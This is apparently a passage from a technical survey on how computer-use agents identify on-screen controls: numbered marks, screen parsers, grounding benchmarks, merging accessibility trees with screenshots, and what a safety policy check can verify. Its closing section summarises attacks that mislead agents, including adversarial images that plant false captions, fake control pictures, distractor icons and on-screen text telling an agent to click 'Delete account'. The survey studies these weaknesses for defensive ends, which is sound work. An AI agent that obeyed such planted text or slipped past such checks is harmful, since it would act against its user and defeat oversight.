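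The same ten people then compared SeeR with TalkBack on tasks in two Chinese shopping and services apps, such as choosing the cheapest product. Half used SeeR first and half used TalkBack first, a better design than Apple's study in that respect. They completed 36 of 37 tasks with SeeR and 34 with TalkBack, which is too small a difference to mean much. But they were faster with SeeR, averaging 38 seconds per task instead of 58, and visited about half as many items.

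SeeR's grouping probably explains much of the time saved, so the study can't isolate the effect of the rewritten labels. Only one of the ten participants used TalkBack in everyday life, which may also have made the baseline slower than it would be for experienced users.

Good native labels were again hard to improve on. In one task, participants had to find the "after-sales" entry on an account page. TalkBack announced "after-sales" as they moved through the controls, while SeeR first presented a broader group about orders that they had to open. One participant found TalkBack more convenient for this reason, and another completed the task with TalkBack but not with SeeR.

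## Numbered marks and agent performance

A screen-reader user who hears a vague label can try the control to find out what it does, but an AI agent has to turn a label into a click. The models of 2023 were bad at this, and could describe the right button but then give coordinates that missed it. In set-of-mark labelling, an early remedy, a program draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, and the model outputs a number instead of coordinates. Screen parsers could supply those boxes for any application. Newer models can point accurately without numbers, so an agent may no longer need a parser, but a policy check has less information to use without one.

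### How the numbers work

*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for ordinary photographs. GPT-4V was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. A separate model divides the picture into regions. A program then numbers each region, starting with the smallest. It ignores any part of a region that smaller regions already cover, and puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If the number would hide a tiny region, the program moves the number slightly to one side.

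The order in which numbers are placed matters when one region contains another. In the profile window, the center of the "Account" pane might fall on the "Save draft" button, and a number placed there would seem to belong to the button. Because the buttons get their numbers first, the pane's number goes into the empty space around them.

For an interface, the boxes can come from a web page's code, an accessibility tree or a screen parser. OmniParser also sends the model a list of each box's text or icon caption. In the profile window, the list might be "1: Public profile, 2: Save draft, 3: Delete account". When asked to keep the changes without publishing them, the model answers "2". The program looks up box 2, which measures 100 × 40 pixels and has its top-left corner at (400, 600), and clicks its centre at (450, 620).

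GPT-4V located objects much more accurately when they were marked with numbers. Yang and colleagues asked it to find 177 described objects in 100 photographs. It was right 25.7% of the time when it had to give coordinates and 86.4% when it could choose a number. Two open models of the period, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks.

The marks can also confuse a model. Yang and colleagues advise against drawing numbers on a picture that already contains many numbers, which would rule out numbered marks on a calculator, a calendar or most spreadsheets. In one photograph, the number for a backpack was on its wearer's upper body, and GPT-4V gave that number when asked for the person.

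### Choosing the right number

Microsoft Research built a test called SeeAssign to measure how often GPT-4V picks the wrong number on an interface. It has 112 hand-written tasks, such as clicking the minimise button, on phone, desktop and web screenshots whose elements OmniParser had numbered. GPT-4V attempted each task twice, once with only the marked image and once with the text list as well. The task counts in the second column are inferred from the percentages.

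| Boxes on the screen | Tasks | Correct with numbers only | Correct with numbers and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 23 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 39 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 50 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All | 112 | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The descriptions cut the number of errors from 33 to 7. GPT-4V could often just find the matching words in the list, instead of having to recognise the icon, work out which number belonged to it and choose, all from one crowded image. Crowded screens remained the hardest, with five of the seven errors, but that is too few errors to establish how large the difference is.

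These results probably overstate how well the method works. Some tasks named the control, as in "click on 'settings'", whereas a real agent has to infer that "keep my changes" means "Save draft". The screenshots also came from ScreenSpot, as did the icons used to train the captioner.

### Missing boxes and wrong numbers

Every SeeAssign task refers to an element that OmniParser had already found, so the test measures whether GPT-4V chooses the right number but not whether OmniParser gives the right element a number. If the parser misses "Delete account", the agent has no number to choose for it.

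Missing boxes may well cause more failures than wrong numbers on desktop screens. OmniParser's detector found about 65% of the elements in the desktop test by Ben Akouche and colleagues. If GPT-4V then chose correctly 90% of the time, as on the crowded SeeAssign screens, it would reach the right element in about 59 of 100 attempts. Missing boxes would account for 35 of the failures and wrong numbers for 6 or 7. The two tests used different screens, so this is only an illustration.

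Yang and colleagues found something similar in photographs. When they replaced the automatically drawn regions with correct ones, the average overlap between GPT-4V's answer and the right region rose from 75.6% to 90.1%. Most of the remaining failures came from ambiguous or incorrect annotations rather than GPT-4V's choices.

Agents often choose the wrong number when a screen repeats the same control. Microsoft Research describes a clock app with seven alarms, each with an identical button to enable it. GPT-4V was asked to switch on the 7:30 alarm, whose button was number 27, but chose a different button. The list was little help because all seven buttons looked alike in it. The researchers suggest describing repeated elements in more detail. A tree that groups each button with its alarm time could provide that detail.

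A policy check can catch some wrong numbers. If the agent means to save the draft but answers "3", the check looks up box 3, finds "Delete account" and prompts the user. A missing box can also offer some protection, because an agent limited to numbers can't deliberately click an element without a number.

A badly drawn box removes that protection. Suppose the parser stretches the "Save draft" box so that it runs from x = 400 to x = 640 pixels, and misses "Delete account", which runs from 510 to 610. The centre of the stretched box is at 520. The agent answers "2", the check reads "Save draft" and allows the action, and the click lands on "Delete account".

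### What parsers added for early models

ScreenSpot tests grounding, the ability to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced this benchmark, which has more than 1,200 instructions for over 600 phone, desktop and web screenshots. GPT-4V found the right place 16.2% of the time on its own and 73.0% with OmniParser.

Most of GPT-4V's gain came from having numbered boxes to choose from. With boxes from a general-purpose detector and no descriptions, it reached 58.4%. Adding descriptions raised this to 68.7%, and using OmniParser's own detector raised it to 73.0%. Icons remained much harder to find than text. On web pages, the full system found 81.3% of text targets but 51.0% of icons and other controls.

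Microsoft Research also tried OmniParser on AITW, a collection of recorded Android tasks. The researchers kept the model and prompt format of an existing GPT-4V agent but replaced its element detector, which recognised 96 types of icon, with OmniParser's detector and captions. The overall score rose from 53.0% to 57.7%, a small gain that is probably due to the replacement because the rest of the setup stayed the same.

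### Reconstructed and native labels compared

Unlike those tests, Muryn and colleagues' Screen2AX-Task measures whether an agent does better with reconstructed labels than with native ones. This is the macOS test in which GPT-4 chose from a list of elements. People drew boxes around interactive elements, and GPT-4 wrote a one-step command for each. GPT-4 then chose an element for each command without seeing the screenshot. An answer counted as correct if the centre of the chosen element was inside the human-drawn box.

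The table also includes the team's results on 172 macOS tasks from ScreenSpot.

| What GPT-4 received | Screen2AX-Task | macOS tasks from ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | not tested | 6.9% |
| Native macOS metadata | 16.9% | not tested |
| OmniParser V2 list | 28.0% | 31.9% |
| Screen2AX, flat list | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Screen2AX, tree | 33.7% | 36.6% |

Screen2AX had an advantage over OmniParser V2, because its detector had trained on other screenshots from the same collection. OmniParser V2 had no such advantage and still beat the native metadata by 11 points. This makes the result for reconstructed labels more convincing than the Screen2AX figure alone would. (The paper's abstract puts the improvement over native metadata at 2.2 times, but the rates in the table work out to 2.0.)

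The test puts native metadata at a disadvantage because GPT-4 received no screenshot. When a native button had no name, GPT-4 knew only its role and position. An agent that also received the screenshot might have recognised the button's icon. The result is therefore stronger evidence about missing names on macOS than about the value of a well-filled accessibility tree.

Even with the best list, GPT-4 failed on two thirds of the commands. Muryn and colleagues trace one failure to a map-marker button captioned "go to next", which GPT-4 didn't choose because of the caption. Bad captions can't explain all the failures, though, because GPT-4 had judged far more of Screen2AX's captions correct than of OmniParser V2's, yet the flat Screen2AX list improved the success rate by less than 3 points. Missing boxes and poor choices by GPT-4 probably caused many of the failures.

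Grouping the elements into a tree added another 3 points. On ScreenSpot, the tree's advantage over the flat list was only four tasks, so the benefit of structure is plausible but not well established.

### OmniParser against agents with page code

Mind2Web consists of recorded tasks on real websites, and an agent passes a step if it chooses the same element and operation as the person who recorded the task. Microsoft Research used it to compare OmniParser with published results for agents that had the page's code. The table gives the share of steps each agent got right on websites outside the benchmark's training data, on whole categories of site outside it, and on new tasks for sites inside it.

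| Agent | Information about the page | New websites | New categories | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | code | 30.1% | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4V, numbered boxes | code and screenshot | 32.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4V, choices in text | code and screenshot | 32.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% |
| MindAct, trained on Mind2Web | code | 38.9% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4V with OmniParser | screenshot | 36.5% | 42.0% | 39.4% |

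OmniParser did better than GPT-4 with page code in all three groups, and better than GPT-4V with text choices in two of them. MindAct, an older system trained on this benchmark, still beat OmniParser on new websites. For the two GPT-4V agents with page code, presenting the choices as text worked nearly twice as well on the new tasks as drawing numbered boxes, which fits the SeeAssign result.

This is only an indirect test of pixels against page code. The agents with code chose from about 50 elements that another model had selected as relevant, so they couldn't choose the right element if that model had left it out. OmniParser's detector was also already familiar with web pages from its training. Its result shows that a reconstructed list can compete with a filtered version of the page's code, at least for GPT-4V.

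Comparing scores from different versions of Mind2Web also requires care. Hugging Face notes that agents in the multimodal version originally chose among named elements from the accessibility tree, and that researchers later adapted it so that agents click based on the screenshot alone, which is much harder.

Single-step scores also predict success on whole tasks poorly. If an agent had a 42% chance of getting each step right and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a five-step task about 1% of the time. But real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, and the scoring may count other valid routes through a recorded task as wrong. In these tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, both now far behind the best models, chose better when a parser gave them a list, but current models may not need one.

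### From parsers to direct coordinates

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) covers programming, creative, engineering, scientific and office software, as well as common operating-system tasks. According to *FocusUI* (2026), it has 1,581 instructions, and its screens average 3,267 × 1,727 pixels. The official ScreenSpot-Pro page lists 977 text targets and 604 icons, from programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. A system gets credit if the point it returns is inside the target.

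In early 2025, GPT-4o alone hit its target on 0.8% of the 1,581 instructions, or about 13. With the parser OmniParser V2, it scored 39.6%, which Lu and colleagues reported as the best average at the time.

The leading systems of late 2026 score more than twice as high, and the published ones return points rather than choosing from a parser's list. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports 85.3%, the top score on the official leaderboard, where the next system scores 82.7%. It also cites higher scores from outside the leaderboard: 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a cropping method called GUI-Lens, and 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.2% for Astra. Neither paper mentions a parser used with Astra, so the model probably pointed by itself, perhaps with some form of zooming.

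| System | ScreenSpot-Pro score | How it finds the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | 0.8% | gives coordinates |
| GPT-4o with OmniParser V2, early 2025 | 39.6% | chooses from the parser's elements |
| GroundGUI-8B, 2026 | 63.9% | gives coordinates |
| GroundCascade, 2026 | 85.3% | compares points from full and zoomed views |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5, 2026 | 87.9% | gives a point after successive crops |
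| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 92.7% or 93.2% | no separate parser named |

Training explains part of this improvement. In *GroundGUI*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 586,000 screenshots with instructions and target locations. In the last stage of training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if its point was inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. The finished model scores 95.2% on ScreenSpot-V2, a version of ScreenSpot with corrected labels, so the older benchmark no longer separates good models well.

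That project still uses OmniParser V2, but only to prepare the training data, and the trained model runs without it. Xie and colleagues checked noisy boxes from accessibility trees and page code against OmniParser's boxes, and discarded any whose IoU with OmniParser's was below 0.5.

Zooming accounts for much of the rest. *GUI-Lens* (2026) describes a method in which the model selects smaller and smaller parts of the screenshot, then points at the target in the last crop. A program converts that point back to the original screen. Suppose the last crop starts at (400, 500) and the program has doubled its width and height. If the model points to (320, 240) in the enlarged crop, the click goes to (400 + 160, 500 + 120), or (560, 620).

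The same model can get very different scores on ScreenSpot-Pro depending on how it zooms. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results for OS-Atlas-7B, a small model for interfaces, and they range from 31.0% to 49.7%. The score therefore measures the whole system, not just the model.

Cropping can also remove context, as it does for icon captions. In GroundCascade, zooming in corrected 184 of the first model's errors but made 42 of its correct answers wrong. The system therefore compares the point from the full screenshot with the point from the crop. If they differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, it uses the crop's point. Otherwise it uses a second model and, if the disagreement persists, gets a final prediction from a new crop without numbered marks.

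The first model's answer is more likely to be right when the two points agree, but it can still be wrong. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it was wrong in 9.8% of the 1,191 cases where the points agreed and in 40.3% of the 390 where they didn't. The comparison also measures only the distance between the points, not whether they are on the same element. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, two points 20 pixels apart count as agreeing even if one is on "Save draft" and the other on "Delete account".

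The studies by Phoulady and Phoulady and by Xie and colleagues mostly compare one way of pointing with another, so these results don't show that a list of elements has become useless to a strong model. Showing that would require testing Astra, or a model of similar ability, on the same screens with and without a parser.

### What a policy check loses

An agent that uses a parser produces a record of every box, every description and the number the agent chose, which another program can inspect. A policy check can read the entry for that number, show it to the user or look for other controls nearby. An agent that predicts coordinates leaves only a point such as (560, 620), even if the model recognised the words "Delete account" when choosing that point.

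Even if the model also names its target, the check can't rely on the click matching the name. The rewards Xie and colleagues used don't help, because they depend only on the point.

A check could instead have a second grounding model locate "Delete account" and compare the result with the click. This works badly if the model can't report that a button is absent. *AdaGround* (2026) explains that every instruction in ScreenSpot-Pro has a target, so the benchmark never rewards a model for declining to answer. In OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, 54 of the 564 instructions refer to elements that aren't on the screen. Xie and colleagues list several models that correctly declined none of the 54, and their own model, which had trained on such cases, declined 12 (22.2%). These are fairly small open models, and larger commercial ones may do better. But a model that nearly always returns a point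 would produce false alarms on windows with no "Delete account" button, and an agent using it might click something else when the intended button is missing.

The remaining option is for the check to run its own parser on the screenshot. If it shares the agent's list instead, a wrong caption causes both programs to make the same mistake. A separate parser may describe the button correctly when the agent has misread it.

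An agent restricted to OmniParser's numbered marks could choose only elements the parser had listed, but an agent can now click elements the parser doesn't find. Astra hits more than nine in ten targets on ScreenSpot-Pro's dense professional screens, while OmniParser's detector found fewer than half of the smaller elements in the desktop test by Ben Akouche and colleagues. The screens and tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a check relying on such a parser would have no entry for many of the small controls a current agent can click accurately.

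## Combining screenshots with a partial accessibility tree

The accessibility tree lists some of the small controls that a parser misses, and the parser can find some of the elements that the tree lacks. Fusion merges the two lists so that a policy check can look up a click in one place. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue for using pixels to complement the tree in this way. In the newer of their Android collections, 73% of input controls have no description.

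Zhang and colleagues left the app's own accessibility data out of Screen Recognition in 2021, although they expected that combining it with the screenshot results would give a more complete description. They found it difficult to extract and merge the two while an app was running. They also had no method for resolving conflicts, particularly when the two sources grouped or ordered elements differently. In the social media app from their user study, for instance, the developers' version of a post and Screen Recognition's version cover the same area, so comparing their bounding boxes doesn't show which grouping to use.

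Zhang and colleagues suggested training one model on both screenshots and accessibility data instead of merging the finished lists from each. Three later systems, UFO², Tactile and Coati, merge the lists with hand-written rules.

### Merging three elements

Suppose the profile window has three faults:

- The tree lists the "Delete account" button with the right role and box but no name.
- The "Public profile" switch is a custom control with no entry in the tree.
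- A pop-up has closed, but the tree still lists its "Continue" button as visible. The box starts at left 500, top 590, measures 120 × 60 pixels and surrounds "Delete account".

The parser finds "Delete account", with a box 4 pixels too far to the right, and the switch. A fusion program could then work through these steps:

1. **Align the coordinates.** On a Mac whose screenshots have two pixels per screen point in each direction, the parser would put a target at (1120, 1240) that the tree puts at (560, 620). The program has to convert one to the other.
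2. **Match the boxes.** The parser's "Delete account" box shares 96 × 40 = 3,840 square pixels with the nameless native button, and together they cover 4,160, so their IoU is 0.92. Its IoU with "Continue" is 4,000 ÷ 7,200 = 0.56. The switch matches nothing.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program treats the pair with an IoU of 0.92 as one element and keeps one entry, usually the native one.
4. **Fill empty fields.** The nameless button takes the name "Delete account" from OCR.
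5. **Add what the tree lacks.** The switch joins the list, with its state unknown unless the parser can read states.
6. **Record the source of each field.** A program using the list can then tell that the button's role came from the tree and its name from OCR.

The matching step relies on overlap between boxes, so it can't match elements that the browser hasn't laid out, which have no box. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) shows the tree from one capture of a Reddit page, where only 448 of 2,730 entries belong to the page. The rest describe the desktop and the browser's own controls.

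None of the six steps removes "Continue", because they discard only the parser's duplicates. The result for each element depends on the merging rule:

| Merging rule | "Delete account" | "Public profile" | "Continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry | listed twice, once without a name | added, state unknown | still listed |
| Native entry wins | listed without a name | added, state unknown | still listed |
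| Native entry wins, OCR fills empty names | listed with its name | added, state unknown | still listed |
| Fill names, drop native entries the parser can't confirm | listed with its name | added, state unknown | removed |

The second rule is the most dangerous here. A check that looks up (560, 620) finds two native entries, one without a name and one called "Continue". If the check uses the named entry, it allows the deletion.

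The last rule gives the right answer in this window, but it would also remove real controls that the parser missed. OmniParser's detector missed about a third of the elements in the desktop test by Ben Akouche and colleagues. A safer version would keep unconfirmed entries and mark them as such.

### UFO² and the overlap threshold

*UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system for running agents on Windows, whose merge follows the second rule. The system first gets the window's controls from Windows UI Automation and keeps those that pass tests such as being visible and enabled. It then runs OmniParser V2 on the screenshot and discards every detection whose IoU with any native control is above 10%. It wraps the remaining detections in the same format as native controls, so later steps treat both alike.

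The paper doesn't describe any step that copies text from a discarded detection into an empty native name. In the profile window, UFO² would therefore discard the box labelled "Delete account" and keep the nameless one. The agent could still read the words because it also receives the screenshot with numbered marks, but a policy check that receives only the merged list could not.

The low threshold works well for removing duplicates. If the native box for "Delete account" fits tightly around its text, as in the earlier example, its IoU with the full button is only 0.28, but that is still above UFO²'s threshold.

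The same threshold can discard a control that is missing from the tree. Suppose the tree lists the "Account" pane as a control but neither of the buttons in it. If the pane measures 230 × 60 pixels, its IoU with each button is 4,000 ÷ 13,800 = 0.29, so UFO² discards both buttons and keeps the pane. If the pane measures 500 × 200, the IoU is 0.04 and UFO² keeps both buttons. Raising the threshold enough to keep the buttons in the smaller pane would also keep the duplicate, whose IoU is 0.28.

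Filtering for enabled controls has a similar side effect. If "Delete account" is greyed out, the filter removes it from the native list. The parser's box for that button then has no native match, so it could be added back to the list as an apparently usable button.

On the two benchmarks that Zhang, Huang and colleagues used, UFO² discarded 27.9% and 56.7% of OmniParser's detections as overlaps. It added the rest as new controls, but the paper doesn't report how many were real.

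### Tactile, Coati and source records

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool layer, mainly for macOS, that existing agents can call. It uses the accessibility tree first, then text located by OCR, and finally visual control for regions such as canvases and video timelines. It labels each candidate on its list with its sources and includes the candidate's role or text, state, position and possible actions.

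Tactile merges two pieces of evidence only if they support the same target. A line of OCR text over a native button can strengthen the button's label, while a line inside a canvas stays a separate candidate that the agent can click by position. The paper gives no overlap threshold for this decision. Tactile converts every position to macOS screen points, measured from the top left, to avoid alignment errors.

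The agent receives a short ranked list, but Tactile saves the full one, so a developer investigating a wrong click can check whether the intended control was missing, filtered out or ranked too low. This matters because the lists can be long. In a recorded Zoom task, the application had 52 candidates at the start and 468 elements after a date picker opened.

A source label for a whole candidate can still be too coarse for a policy check. If the label on "Delete account" is "accessibility and OCR", it doesn't identify which source supplied the name. A record for each field would:

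| Field | "Delete account" | "Public profile" | "Continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | OCR | OCR | tree |
| Role | tree | parser | tree |
| State | tree | unknown | tree |
| Position | tree, confirmed by parser | parser | tree, unconfirmed |

The source of each label is easy to lose when a system puts everything into a common format. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends an accessibility snapshot as the main input, with a vision model for charts, canvases and games. The vision model returns items in the snapshot's style, such as a numbered reference with the label "14 November". The agent can then use the same commands for all items, but a reader of the list can't tell a native label from a reconstructed one unless the format has a field for it.

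Coati, an agent that users install as an Android app, relies on the accessibility tree when enough of its entries are visible, labelled and usable. On those screens, it runs OCR only on unlabelled elements that aren't images (Ying, Shi and colleagues, *Coati*, 2026). For canvases and games, it uses a vision model to describe the screenshot instead. On a form that mixes native text fields with painted switches, it merges the vision model's description into the tree.

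An early version let OCR replace the vision model's text. This improved the results overall but damaged some correct labels. For example, "1.3M subscribers" became "3M sul", and "Background" became "F Backgr". In the final version, OCR never overwrites existing text. It can fill an empty name or add a line that the vision model missed, and it can move an element only when there is a single possible match. The final version also ignores lines that OCR read with low confidence.

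Ying and colleagues tested these rules on 28 vision-model descriptions of 14 screens. OCR raised the share of elements found from 51.7% to 63.7% and the share with exactly the right text from 49.2% to 57.6%, without making any element worse. The sample is small, and the evidence about merging with a tree is only indirect because the test combined OCR with a vision model. Positions remained poor even after the repair, with only 32% of the points that Coati would tap falling inside the right element, so Coati uses native boxes wherever it can.

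Coati doesn't run OCR on a native element that already has a name, so a policy check can't rely on it to detect a wrong name.

### What merging adds to an agent's success

Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) created *Windows Agent Arena*, which tests agents on 154 tasks in Windows applications. They ran their own agent with three kinds of parser, each with and without the Windows accessibility tree. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed with two OpenAI models.

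| Parser | GPT-4V, no tree | GPT-4V, with tree | GPT-4o, no tree | GPT-4o, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models | 8.6% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Microsoft's own models | 11.3% | 13.1% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| OmniParser | 12.5% | 19.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Across these and two smaller models, adding the tree helped in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was about 11 tasks, for GPT-4V with OmniParser. GPT-4o, using the same parser, completed about one task fewer with the tree than without it, which could easily be chance. Bonatti and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more precise boxes, since badly drawn ones often led the agent to choose the wrong element.

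Reading the tree took from a few seconds to several minutes on complex screens. The experiment shows how much the tree improves on a parser alone, but it did not test the tree alone, so it doesn't show how much a parser would help an organisation that already uses native labels.

A smaller experiment by the same team, on recorded web tasks from Mind2Web, does test the sources separately. GPT-4o got 36.9% of steps right with marks from the page's code, 38.3% with marks from pixels and 35.1% with both. When the input also included an unmarked image of the page, it got 45.2% right with marks from both sources and 40.7% with the code's marks alone. The extra marks may have cluttered the page, and the unmarked image may have compensated by showing the page without them.

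Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared all three options for UFO² on Windows Agent Arena and on OSWorld-W, a set of 49 Windows tasks. They used GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

| Source of controls | Arena, GPT-4o | Arena, o1 | OSWorld-W, GPT-4o | OSWorld-W, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree only | 23.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 24.5% |
| OmniParser V2 only | 26.6% | 20.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Both | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.4% | 28.6% |

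The paper describes the combination as consistently better than either source, but with GPT-4o it only tied with the better source on each benchmark. With o1, it beat the better source by four tasks out of 154 on one benchmark and two out of 49 on the other. Its advantage may be reliability. OmniParser was the better single source in one of the four model and benchmark pairings and the accessibility tree was better in the other three, while the combination never did worse than either.

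Even these gains are uncertain. The paper's main results table lists the tree-only version at 16.3% on OSWorld-W with either model, well below the 22.4% and 24.5% here. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than any gain from merging on that benchmark.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues had blamed undetected controls for more than 62% of the tree-only version's failures on Windows Agent Arena, but merging the tree with parsed screenshots turned only 9.9% of those failures into successes. In the other cases, the parser may have missed the control too, or the agent may have had the control and failed for another reason.

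Tactile's evaluation compares agents on macOS tasks with and without the whole tool layer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 41.1% of tasks without it and 50.0% with it. On tasks where the accessibility tree was missing or unreliable at important steps, the completion rate rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. These percentages fit a set of 36 tasks, so Codex probably completed 12 instead of 10. The rate rose more on tasks with a useful tree, from 45.2% to 55.3%. Tactile also lets agents press native controls directly and check the result, so these figures don't isolate the effect of combining screenshots with the tree.

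Liu and colleagues also report gains for four agents on 96 of the macOS tasks, but the comparison heavily favours Tactile. They compared a single baseline run with the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the baseline. If Tactile made no difference and the runs were independent, a task that an agent completes half the time would pass 88% of the time under this rule. Liu and colleagues call the result an upper bound.

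Some of the benefit of a combined system may come from tidying the accessibility tree. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) detects pop-ups that block the rest of the window, removes redundant entries and reorganises what remains. This cut the input to 22% of its original length and raised the success rate on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

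Recent benchmarks differ on which input is standard. *DSAgentBench* (2026) gives agents both the screenshot and the accessibility tree in its main experiments. *OS-Omni* (2026) supports the combination but reserves it for alternative protocols, debugging and ablation studies. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), agents generally did better with the tree than with screenshots, but the main tests use screenshots because accessibility data is often unavailable in real deployments. These choices concern how well an agent performs, and a policy check may need the tree even when a strong agent doesn't.

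### Conflicts that overlap cannot settle

Suppose the tree names the button at (560, 620) "Continue" and OCR reads "Delete account" on it. The high IoU shows that both names belong to the same button, but not which name is right. The developer may have copied a button and forgotten to change its name, or OCR may have misread the screen. A program can rule out some misreadings by comparing the spelling, since "Delete acc0unt" is one character away from "Delete account", while "Continue" isn't close to either.

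The OCR text and the native name can differ harmlessly. A close button might show only an "X" but have the native name "Close", which is a better label. Always using the OCR text would lose good names like this one, and always using the tree would hide errors like the wrong "Continue". Keeping both names, with their sources, at least lets the program that uses them choose.

Merging relies on both lists describing the same moment, but a slow tree query can finish after the window has changed, which can leave stale entries in the result. A program could take a screenshot before and after reading the tree, and start again if the two screenshots differ. This wouldn't remove the "Continue" button in the example, because its entry stays in the tree long after the pop-up has closed.

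When one element contains another, a large overlap between their boxes may be correct. A common rule selects the smallest box that contains the click, so a button is chosen over the surrounding pane. In the profile window, this rule also selects "Delete account" over the stale "Continue", but only because the "Continue" box is larger. If the stale box measured 80 × 30 pixels and covered the click, the rule would select "Continue" instead.

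The tree can also contain duplicates, such as a button and the text inside it. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a rule that removes text if its parent's name already contains the same words, except when the parent is an element such as a heading or paragraph. If the button has no name, the rule keeps the text, and a fusion program can copy it up to the button. Coati does something similar by letting containers inherit useful labels from the elements inside them. The fusion program has to stop copying at the button, though, because an "Account" pane that inherited both labels wouldn't help identify what was clicked.

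### Disagreement as a warning

A large mismatch between two descriptions can show that one is unusable. Coati compares the vision model's description with OCR text from the same screenshot. If less than 30% of the description's text matches the OCR text, Coati discards the description and requests another. Ying and colleagues found that this check caught a real fault in an outside service, which was mixing up the responses to different requests and returning descriptions of other images.

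A similar comparison could have exposed a fault in Coati's own tree. Android marks everything beneath a touchable window as invisible, and Coati shows its progress in such a window over the app. With the window in place, only 2 of the app's 63 entries remained in the tree. After the developers let touches pass through the window while reading the tree, 62 entries came back. A policy check that displays its own panel on Android could have the same problem, and a nearly empty tree beside a screenshot full of text would be a strong sign of it.

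A native entry without a match in the screenshot is weak evidence that the entry is wrong, because parsers miss many real elements. With OmniParser's detector, a check that treated every unmatched entry as suspicious might flag about a third of correctly listed controls. A detected element with no native entry is also to be expected in an application that draws its own controls.

Two readable but unrelated names on one button are more informative, because a missed detection can't explain them. Liu and colleagues plan to add stronger consistency checks between the tree, OCR and the image in later versions of Tactile. They would first need to know how often native names and visible text differ in legitimate software, since that determines how many false alarms a person would have to handle. None of the fusion studies covered here reports this rate, but a team could estimate it by running OCR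 on the named buttons in the applications it uses and reviewing the mismatches by hand.

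## Tests on screens designed to deceive

The accuracy figures so far come from screens that nobody designed to fool a parser. Someone who controls part of a screen can cause three kinds of error. A tampered image in the profile window might lead the parser to label the real "Delete account" button "Save draft". An advertisement might contain a picture of a "Save draft" button, which the parser would report as a control of the application. Or the parser might correctly read a line of text telling the reader to click "Delete account", and the agent might obey it as if the user had written it.

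None of the studies covered here measures how many of a screen parser's boxes or icon captions an attacker can corrupt. The closest evidence comes from studies of ad detectors, photo captioners and agents that work from marked screenshots.

### False labels on real elements

Some ad blockers look for advertisements in the rendered page, because websites disguise them in the page's code. *AdVersarial* (2018) reports that altered images misled seven ad detectors with 100% success. In one case, a user's altered picture in a Facebook post made an ad blocker remove another user's content. Those detectors are now outdated, but the case shows that content in one part of a screen can change how a program labels another part.

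The most direct test of a captioner is also a few years old. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with shopping, classifieds and forum sites. In the image tests, the attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change only their own picture, and only by amounts that people wouldn't notice. The picture covered less than 5% of the page. The agent used GPT-4o, with three arrangements for captions:

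| Source of captions | Captions with the attacker's message | Attacks that achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | not applicable | 10% |

GPT-4o acted on only about a third of the false captions from the separate captioner, but the attack still succeeded three times as often as it did without captions. Part of the difference is that the attacker had access to the separate captioner's weights, which were public, but not to GPT-4o's. OmniParser's weights are also public, so its captioner has the same weakness. However, the test used product photographs, and strangers can rarely change the icons in a desktop application, so the result is most relevant to screens that show images supplied by other people.

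Wu, Shah and colleagues also added a second model that reviewed the agent's finished attempt and could reject it and request another. When the reviewer had a true caption, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When it had the same false caption as the agent, the rate rose to 36%, because the reviewer accepted more harmful attempts and rejected some good ones. A policy check that takes its labels from the agent's own parser would similarly rely on the same false labels as the agent.

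Attackers can also target the position of the click. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) tested three grounding models on ScreenSpot-V2. Attacks succeeded much more often at low resolution, and desktop icons were the easiest targets for attacks that aimed to send the click to a chosen place. Low resolution also reduced accuracy on unaltered screenshots, from 82% to 45% for one model and from 87% to 70% for another. A parser that shrinks screenshots to save time may likewise be easier to attack and less accurate, but the study didn't test one.

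### Pictures of controls that aren't there

A parser identifies a button by its appearance, which is easy to copy. Grounding models confuse similar-looking elements even without an attacker. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes models that confuse a spreadsheet's formula bar with a browser's search bar because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness by adding ordinary icons to a screenshot to draw the agent's click away from the right element. Each icon is harmless in itself, so it passes safety filters that look for malicious content.

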